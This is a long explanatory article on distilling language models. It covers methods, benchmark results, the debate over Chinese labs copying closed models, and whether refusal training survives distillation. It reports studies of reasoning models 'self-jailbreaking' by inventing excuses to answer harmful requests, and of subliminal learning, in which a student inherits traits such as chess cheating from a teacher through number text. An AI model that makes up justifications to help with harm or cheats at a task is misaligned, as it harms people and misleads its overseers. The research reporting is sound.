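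The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student rather than a larger model. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the model's earlier version raised the score back to 83% without reducing its knowledge of the documents.

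### What the method needs from the teacher

On-policy distillation is much harder with a closed teacher model. Step 3 requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and Yan and colleagues point out that even services that return some probabilities typically don't return those.

Like other methods that match probabilities, this one also usually needs the student and teacher to share a tokenizer. If the student treats "1071" as one token and the teacher splits it into four digits, the teacher has no single probability to compare with the student's. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to make the method work across model families. Trace distillation avoids this problem because each model can split the same text in its own way.

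The teacher also has to resemble the student. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen student using a mathematics teacher made by applying reinforcement learning to the student itself. The student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 45.4% to 51.5%. When they replaced that teacher with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that was much better at mathematics, the student's score barely changed, ending at 45.6%. When they also compared the larger teacher and the student on the 64 most likely tokens instead of on single tokens, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the score fell to 0.9%. With the original teacher, the two ways of comparing tokens had worked about equally well.

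Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the low probability that the larger teacher assigned to the student's text. The divergence at the start was 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the teacher made from the student. Most of the scores were therefore negative, and a negative score discourages one token without indicating which of the many alternatives the student should write. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (2026) reports a similar result at Nvidia, where Kimi K2.6 was a stronger model than the company's own small Nemotron but a worse teacher. The cause is less clear in that case because it was an early trial and Kimi used a different tokenizer and trace format.

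Training can also go wrong after early gains. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a very small student learning logic puzzles improved at first, then collapsed midway through training and never caught up with its teacher. Nvidia found in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that some test scores peaked within a few steps and then declined.

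For these reasons, developers usually start with trace distillation and then switch to the on-policy method. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text can teach the student words and procedures it would never have produced, whereas on-policy scores can only make it more or less likely to write things it already writes. Qwen3's six smaller models went through both phases, with teachers of 32 and 235 billion parameters. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same sequence for the small models in Alibaba's image-reading family. Starting with trace distillation may be why large teachers worked for Qwen but not for Ma and colleagues, whose student had learned from other models' text.

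### Several specialist teachers for one student

In 2026 many developers began using on-policy distillation to combine abilities in one large model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and office tasks at the same time tends to improve one at the expense of another. In its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the phone maker Xiaomi proposed training a separate specialist model for each subject and distilling them all into one student. The student answers a question, and only the specialist in that subject scores the answer.

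Ma and colleagues, several of whom work at Xiaomi, compared this with other ways of combining skills. Their normalised score is 0 for the student before training and 1 for the specialists, averaged over mathematics, following instructions and fixing real software:

| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 45.4 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
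| Specialist teachers | 54.8 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |
| Reinforcement learning on everything at once | 52.7 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Trace distillation | 51.6 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 48.5 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.775 |

Trace distillation matched the on-policy method on the 2025 AIME and beat it on IFBench. It fell well behind only on software tasks, where the model works through up to 50 rounds of reading files and running code. This fits the drift explanation, since an early mistake in a long task can affect more of the later steps, but one experiment with three subjects isn't enough to confirm it. Averaging the specialists' weights scored 0.328, while a more careful merging method scored 0.857.

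The approach spread quickly. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* follows it from Xiaomi in January to DeepSeek's V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, each with more than ten specialists. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve specialists. Because only one specialist scores each response, adding specialists doesn't increase the computing needed for scoring. The approach also lets separate teams work on separate subjects, and a team whose training run fails can restart it without disturbing the others. Some developers still use traces for this step. MAI-Thinking-1's developers, for example, trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on the specialists' traces, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

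### Traces that both models write

Some methods train the student partly on its own text without having the teacher score it. Yan and colleagues had the student begin an answer, cut it off at a random point, and had the teacher continue it. They kept the continuations that passed their quality checks and fine-tuned the student on the combined text. This method needs only text from the teacher, so the two models can use different tokenizers.

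Training on 7,700 such examples, mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones, had a small benefit. The student's score stayed at 83.3% on the 2024 AIME and rose from 74.2% to 74.8% on the 2025 exam. When Yan and colleagues trained only on the teacher's part of each answer, the scores fell to 80.8% and 72.3%, which suggests that training on the student's part helped.

*Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models* describes a method in which the teacher and student write each trace together. The teacher proposes the next token, and the program keeps it only if the student assigns it at least a set minimum probability. Otherwise the student supplies its own token and the teacher continues from there. The researchers used this method on Qwen3-0.6B, a model so small that ordinary training on the s1 project's traces had lowered its average accuracy by 20.5%. Training on the jointly written traces raised its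 accuracy by 4.9%.

The researchers blame the failure of ordinary traces on a few tokens to which the student assigns probabilities below 1%. This seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' earlier finding that the most useful responses are those that are likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student. But Yan and colleagues averaged probabilities over whole sentences and used a student almost seven times larger. The two findings could both be right if unfamiliar reasoning helps a student but very unlikely individual tokens hinder its learning. The interleaved traces also worked only for the student that had helped to write them. Other small models, including Qwen3-1.7B, needed their own set, so this approach is less convenient than publishing one dataset for everyone.

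### Passing a small model's gains to a larger one

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for large models because they have to generate many responses. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, ran it on a small model and transferred the improvement to a larger one. Ordinary on-policy distillation fails here because the student also learns the small model's weaknesses. In their test of that method, a seven-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 56.7% to about 50% after distillation from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%.

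Their solution was to transfer only what reinforcement learning had changed. If *q*<sub>before</sub> and *q*<sub>after</sub> are the small model's distributions before and after that training, each token *v* gets the score

$$r_t(v) = \log q_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q_{\text{before}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The student writes its own responses and learns to favour tokens with high scores, while a penalty of strength *α* keeps it close to its original distribution, *p*<sub>0</sub>. For a single position, the best solution is

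$$p_{\text{new}}(v) \propto p_0(v)\left(\frac{q_{\text{after}}(v)}{q_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose reinforcement learning moved the small model's probabilities for "so", "hence" and "thus" from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, making "hence" twice as likely. With *α* = 1, a larger student that starts at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would move to 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. It shifts in the same direction as the small model but keeps most of its original preference for "so".

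With this method, the same seven-billion-parameter student rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B, which already scored well above the small teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

The transfer took about four hours on eight chips, or 32 chip-hours, but the small model has to be trained with reinforcement learning first. By Feng and colleagues' figures, 1,500 steps of that training took about 5,120 chip-hours on the small model and 10,240 on the seven-billion-parameter one. Including the reinforcement learning, the first transfer takes about half as much compute as training the larger model directly, and each further transfer takes only 32 chip-hours.

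The scores become unreliable when the student writes text that neither version of the small model would have produced, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be large without meaning much. Feng and colleagues therefore limited responses to 2,000 tokens during training. In one test, raising the limit to 6,000 lowered the average AIME score from 48.8% to 45.6%. The best *α* also differed between pairs of models, so they adjusted it automatically during training.

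## How much capability the traces transfer

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 in early 2025 are old by the standards of the field, but they are a useful starting point because all six of its students trained on the same 800,000 examples. The scores below, from *DeepSeek-R1*, include GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time that answered without a long reasoning trace:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
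|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

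The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, yet it reached 91% of R1's AIME score and 87% of its scores in science and programming. The smallest student did much worse on everything except the easier mathematics test. It beat GPT-4o at mathematics but scored lower at programming and science, and its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. This fits Ye and colleagues' conclusion that traces can't supply knowledge a model lacks.

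The students trailed R1 partly because they were less reliable. When DeepSeek had each model answer every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the smallest student's score rose from 28.9% to 52.7%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student reached 86.7%, the same as R1 under that method.

### Traces compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student trained on R1's traces. The student also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and by 7 on GPQA Diamond. Using each model's most common answer from 64 attempts raised the AIME scores to 60.0% and 83.3%, which still left a gap of about 23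 points.

The comparison probably understates what a developer can get from traces, because DeepSeek gave its students no reinforcement learning after fine-tuning and expected that doing so would have raised their scores substantially. But it also leaves out the cost of creating R1, and a better reinforcement-learning recipe might have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with seven billion and 16 billion parameters produced no real improvement on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Alibaba later compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation and also got better results with a teacher.

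Small models have since outperformed R1. Yan and colleagues' four-billion-parameter student beat it by nearly nine points on the 2024 AIME. SWE-bench Verified, a common software benchmark, gives a model a description of a bug in a real Python project and checks its fix with hidden tests. R1 scored 49.2%. Ornith (2026), which develops open-weight models, reports 70.6% for a nine-billion-parameter model that can run on a phone in compressed form, and 79.0% for a 35-billion-parameter model.

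Those figures are Ornith's own, and they show how well small models perform but don't measure how much capability traces transfer. Ornith trains its models with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model sets itself new tasks, builds the tools and instructions for attempting them, and learns from the results. Small models are further behind on some other tests, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Ornith's two small models scored 47.0% and 68.5% on it, against 85.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

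### When a small student does better with simpler traces

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that the best traces for a large student can be the wrong ones for a small student. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to one set of 7,500 competition problems. For one comparison, an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote long traces and an ordinary Qwen model of the same size wrote short ones. For the other, two ordinary Qwen models with 72 and 3 billion parameters were the teachers. The Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests were:

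| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to three billion parameters did better with short traces, and those of seven billion or more did better with long ones. The Llama students followed the same pattern. The small teacher was better than the large one only for students of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. The three-billion-parameter student was the same model as the small teacher, so it was training on its own solutions, and it scored only 0.3 points higher with the 72-billion-parameter teacher.

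Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Each model answered each question once, and the AIME, with only 30 problems, counts for a fifth of the average. The three-billion-parameter Qwen student solved one AIME problem after training on long traces and three after training on short ones. That two-problem difference accounts for 1.3 of the 3.1 points between its averages. The 1.5-billion-parameter result is harder to dismiss, because that student also scored more than ten points lower on MATH, a much larger test, after training on long traces.

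Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow a long argument. The gap between long and short traces was much smaller for a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained specially on mathematics. DeepSeek's smallest student also started from a mathematics model of that size and was trained on about a hundred times as many examples, which may be why R1's long traces worked well on it. The three-billion-parameter threshold is therefore not fixed, but depends on the student's existing knowledge and probably on how much data it gets.

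The three-billion-parameter student averaged 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, better than with either kind alone. It averaged only 33.5 when its long traces came from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 student. This fits the earlier result, in which ordinary traces made Qwen3-0.6B worse.

Every student in Li's experiment saw the same problems, so those trained on long traces used more compute. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) accounted for the extra compute. One teacher answered the same questions with and without a reasoning trace, and students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on one kind of answer or the other. For the same amount of compute, students trained on answers without traces often performed better. Traces were more worthwhile for larger students, especially on open-ended problems that need several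 steps of reasoning.

Whether traces beat ordinary answers can depend on whether the gain is measured per question or per unit of compute. If a trace has 6,000 tokens and an ordinary answer has 600, one trace takes about as much compute as ten ordinary answers. A developer with few questions and plenty of compute should care about the gain per question, and traces do well on that measure once the student is large enough. A developer with unlimited questions and little compute may do better with short answers.

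### Full traces compared with summaries

Closed reasoning models usually show customers a summary of the trace, and a student model may learn less from the summary than from the full trace. Anthropic tested this on Claude Opus 4.8 and published the result with *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026). A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

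The difference of 8.6 points is 43 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If each student attempted each problem once, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 2.7 points, so luck in the test would rarely produce an 8.6-point gap. That standard error doesn't include luck in training, and two students trained on the same data can also score differently.

The test measures how much more the student gains from the teacher's full traces than from summaries of them. Measuring the total gain from distillation would also require the student's score before training. If the student had started at 40%, full traces would have added 40.4 points and summaries 31.8, or 79% as much. If it had started at 65%, summaries would have added only 44% as much as full traces. Hiding the full traces would give a closed model's developer only modest protection in the first case, but would block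 more than half of the benefit in the second.

The benchmark also has flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in about 82 (59.4%) of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed to solve. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The student trained on full traces was already close to that score, so the benchmark had little room to show a larger advantage.

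The other fault, memorization, could have exaggerated the advantage. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. On one problem, GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included a recollection of the project's release notes, which pointed to a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description omitted. If Claude's traces contained similar recollections, a student could have learned them from the full traces, while a summary might have left them out. Some of the 43 extra problems solved would then reflect memory rather than better programming. A newer benchmark would help, though new benchmarks quickly become less useful. On SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

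OpenAI reported a similar test in November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Students trained on exact traces of programming and defensive security work outperformed students trained on high-level summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). OpenAI made the comparison after a light round of reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, so the advantage survived at least some further training. Both companies have an interest in showing that their hidden traces are valuable, but the result is plausible, since Griot and colleagues also found that students lost accuracy when a second model shortened the traces. Very small students might lose less, and some of the students Li and colleagues tested would have done better with shorter traces.

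### How much distillation explains Chinese open models

The biggest argument about trace distillation is over Chinese companies like DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, whose open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic says that unauthorised extraction lets companies imitate leading models in a fraction of the time and cost of developing the same abilities themselves, and that overseas laboratories have used it extensively to keep pace with American ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise argues that it gives Chinese developers a reliable way to follow the leaders even faster.

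Lambert thinks this overstates the effect. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer would collect some questions, have a leading model answer them, and fine-tune its own model on the answers as a starting point. It would then have to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

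The amount of text is consistent with a substantial effect. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, based on figures Anthropic published in February 2026. By comparison, all six of DeepSeek's R1 students learned from a set of 4.3 billion tokens. Lambert accepts that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model, but he considers the roughly 150,000 exchanges DeepSeek collected too few to have had much effect on its next large model. Volume is also a crude measure, because a company may discard much of what it collects or use it for small experiments.

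DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters also seems to support Anthropic, since training on traces produced an AIME score 25.6 points higher than reinforcement learning did. But that student learned from a much larger model, whereas the models in this dispute are themselves very large, and reinforcement learning improves large models much more. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its 671-billion-parameter base model without first fine-tuning it on traces, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The finished R1, which did learn from some written traces, scored 79.8%, so at least for competition mathematics, most of the gain did not require a teacher.

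The base model's training data may already have included other models' reasoning from the web, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1, the first of the current reasoning models. With reinforcement learning, it reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's ordinary instruction-trained version. This shows that a model can learn to reason without copying a reasoning model, although a model of the same size trained on R1's traces scored far higher.

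More recently, the American company Cognition applied its own reinforcement learning to two finished models that Moonshot had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Cognition tested them on FrontierCode, its own benchmark of whether a model can write changes good enough for a real software project. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 Code's score rose from 30.1% to 42.3%, and *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. Lambert is therefore right that there is still a lot to gain from more reinforcement learning, but the experiments don't show how Moonshot reached 30.1% or 44.2%.

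Lambert also points out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been a teacher for Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Moonshot could still have used earlier Claude models as teachers for K3. Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, as the OpenThoughts experiments found, so a Chinese developer might do as well with an open-weight teacher. If so, blocking access to Claude would slow that developer down less than Anthropic's argument implies.

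Lambert's argument is weakest where he separates distillation from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the student must write its own attempts, but a closed model can supply the tasks and grade the results. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that some companies used Claude to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. LawAI, a legal research organisation, also includes using a leading model as a judge or verifier in today's broader sense of distillation. Lambert says that finding good questions is often the hardest part of building a training set. He doubts that using Claude as a grader helps much, because such grades are messy and the strongest models cost too much to use that way. Using a model to write tasks is cheaper, since each task can be used for many attempts.

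Test scores don't establish how much distillation contributed either. Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to Claude Fable 5.1's 91.4%, but on the newer Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 21.5% to Fable's 55.8%. This pattern could appear if a model had copied narrow skills from a teacher, or if its developer had done all its own training but concentrated on the older test. Some Chinese models also introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that they trained on its text. This is evidence of distillation, but it doesn't show how much distillation added to the models' capability.

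On the current evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese developers time, particularly in fields where they have no strong model of their own. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled American models' cybersecurity abilities, which is the kind of use Lambert describes. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that Chinese models are mainly copies, because reinforcement learning can produce large gains without a closed teacher. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much of a model's capability comes from distillation. For example, Moonshot's score on FrontierCode rose by 14 points between Kimi K2.7 Code and Kimi K3, but outsiders can't separate the effects of a new base model, new data and more reinforcement learning.

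To measure directly how much capability the traces transfer, a developer would have to fine-tune one copy of a base model on a closed model's traces and a second copy on an open-weight model's traces, leave a third without any teacher's traces, and then train all three with the same reinforcement learning. The tasks and graders would have to come from somewhere other than the closed model, or it would influence all three copies.

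## Whether safety behaviour survives distillation and release

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with crimes or weapons, but this training often doesn't carry over to smaller models distilled from them. In most tests, models answer harmful requests more often after learning from reasoning traces than before, even when the traces cover only mathematics and science. Publishing the weights also lets anyone remove whatever safety training is left.

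### How a careful teacher can produce a careless student

One reason is that the training set contains few or no refusals. A developer building a mathematics set has no reason to ask the teacher how to steal credit cards, so the teacher never has to refuse. If it did refuse a question, the answer check would discard the refusal for not matching the known solution. DeepSeek's examples were mostly mathematics and programming.

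The teacher model may also be less safe than it seems. DeepSeek generated its reasoning examples with an unfinished R1 that had not yet been trained for harmlessness. Even the finished R1 depended partly on DeepSeek's external risk-control system, a filter that a student doesn't acquire by training on R1's traces. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the model's rate of unsafe responses as about 10% with this filter and over 20% without it.

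The student usually has some safety training, but learning to reason weakens it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models built from them did so for between 60% and 95%. One of these reasoning models, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples, like its predecessor s1. Others had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so copying a teacher's text can't be the only cause.

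These models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. But for 20% to 60% of their harmful answers, the trace included an excuse for complying. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. When they had a model rewrite such sentences without the excuse, its internal signs of willingness to comply no longer rose. Self-jailbreaking doesn't explain the remaining harmful answers, whose traces contained no excuse.

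### Harm rates before and after distillation

Two other studies measured students at opposite ends of the size range. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, trained very small models on an OpenAI model's solutions to reasoning puzzles. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, compared three published 32-billion-parameter students with Alibaba's ordinary Qwen chat model of that size. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely:

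| Student | Parameters | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | AdvBench | 52.5 | 72.5 |
| BLOOM | 1.1B | AdvBench | 28.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | AdvBench | 45.0 | 83.8 |
| LIMO | 32B | BeaverTails | 16.7 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek's R1 student | 32B | BeaverTails | 16.7 | 50.7 |
| s1.1 | 32B | BeaverTails | 16.7 | 60.4 |

All six rates rose, but the numbers aren't comparable across tests. The small models were tested on only 80 requests each and were already poor at refusing. BeaverTails also includes some fairly innocent questions. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful answer is s1.1 correctly naming a Spanish swear word, so a score of 60.4% doesn't mean the model helped with 60% of dangerous requests.

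*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared the safety in Chinese of the six models DeepSeek distilled from R1 with that of the models they started from. The distilled models were about two percentage points worse at identifying risky content, but distillation partly reduced their rate of harmful responses. Distillation therefore often weakens safety, but not always.

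### Restoring refusals, and the cost in ability

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the student again on refusals. Huang and colleagues did this to s1.1 with two sets of 1,000 examples. One paired each harmful question with short, fixed reasoning and a direct refusal. The other came from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning traces about safety.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
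|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen, 32B | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 plus short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 plus SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary Qwen model. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Huang and colleagues call the lost ability a "safety tax". Their result contradicts the paper that introduced the dataset. *SafeChain* (2025) tested R1 students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and presents the dataset as a way to make reasoning models safer while preserving their reasoning. On DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point, but the harm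 rate fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO, the harm rate didn't fall at all.

Yong and Bach avoided the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause by adding safety examples to the original training set rather than training on them afterwards. They mixed 50 safety traces with s1.1's 1,000 ordinary examples and retrained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from the start. It refused over 95% of harmful requests and did no worse on GPQA Diamond or MATH-500. A likely explanation is that a final round of training on safety alone weakens reasoning, just as training on reasoning alone weakens safety. But the two studies also used different model sizes and safety data, so timing may not explain the whole difference. In about 37% of its safe responses, the retrained model still made excuses for complying before it refused.

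Students need good safety traces to learn safe behaviour. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students remained unsafe after training on a reasoning model's own safe responses. Many of those responses went back and forth before the refusal, or identified the danger only late in the trace. Discarding every trace with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data, so having the teacher avoid those patterns was more efficient.

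Training on refusals without traces can also make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes three students with two to eight billion parameters that learned from a teacher's refusals. Restricting the data to simple refusals made the two larger students somewhat safer than before distillation, but the smallest became less safe. All three got worse at grade-school mathematics.

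Ma, Yuan and colleagues changed the training procedure instead of the data. After each pass through the examples, they moved the student's weights partway back toward their previous values. They also skipped the half of the trace tokens for which the student's predictions were already most certain. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student then gave safe answers to 69% of harmful requests, compared with 16% after standard distillation. Compared with the standard student, it scored only 36% instead of 65% on puzzles like those in the training set, but did slightly better on unfamiliar tests. Newer work tries to avoid this trade-off with reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, describes a method that first teaches a model to reason about safety and then rewards it for responses that a program can verify.

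A single answer can also be a poor measure of a model's safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) sampled eight responses to each harmful request from student models trained on safety reasoning. For many of the requests that a student had first answered unsafely, more than half of the eight responses were safe, which shows that the students had learned to refuse but did so unreliably.

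### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Checking the traces for harmful content may not be enough, because a student can pick up traits that its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
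2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without mentioning cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often becomes more likely to say "cat". In the original experiments, this happened when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

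Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ<sub>T</sub>. For an input *x*, let the matrix *J<sub>x</sub>* describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then change by about *J<sub>x</sub>*Δ<sub>T</sub>. If the student takes one small step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own weights change by

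$$\Delta_S = \eta \sum_x J_x^\top J_x \Delta_T \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \sum_x \lVert J_x \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the effect. Its number output is *a* + *b*, its preference for cats is *a*, and both weights start at 1. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises *a* to 1.2, which also raises its number output from 2 to 2.2. A student trained only to match that number output adjusts both weights equally and ends with 1.1 and 1.1, so it gains half of the teacher's added preference for cats. But a student that started with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 would have to lower its number output from 3 to 2.2. Its weights would end at 1.6 and 0.6, so its preference for cats would fall.

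The theorem covers only one small step from the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that real distillation takes many steps, and that the later ones aren't guaranteed to stay aligned with the teacher's change. The theorem also doesn't predict how strongly a trait will transfer.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the background instructions used in its training, but 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%.

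Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a very small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. Among students that named the target animal more often than any student in a control group, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but only 2.5 points across two model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student.

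A student that shares its teacher's starting model can pick up behaviours as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences did the same for 23.5% of such prompts, but never for prompts with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated in every game against a chess program. The training sequences again contained only numbers, but its student cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Both experiments trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens, not just on the numbers it wrote.

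Subliminal learning is probably a minor risk for an outsider who trains a Qwen model on traces from R1 or Claude. It matters more when a developer distils specialist teachers back into the model they came from, because the teachers and student then share a starting point. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also transfer through on-policy distillation, the usual method in such cases, and in fewer training steps than through training on the teacher's text.

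### What changes when the weights are public

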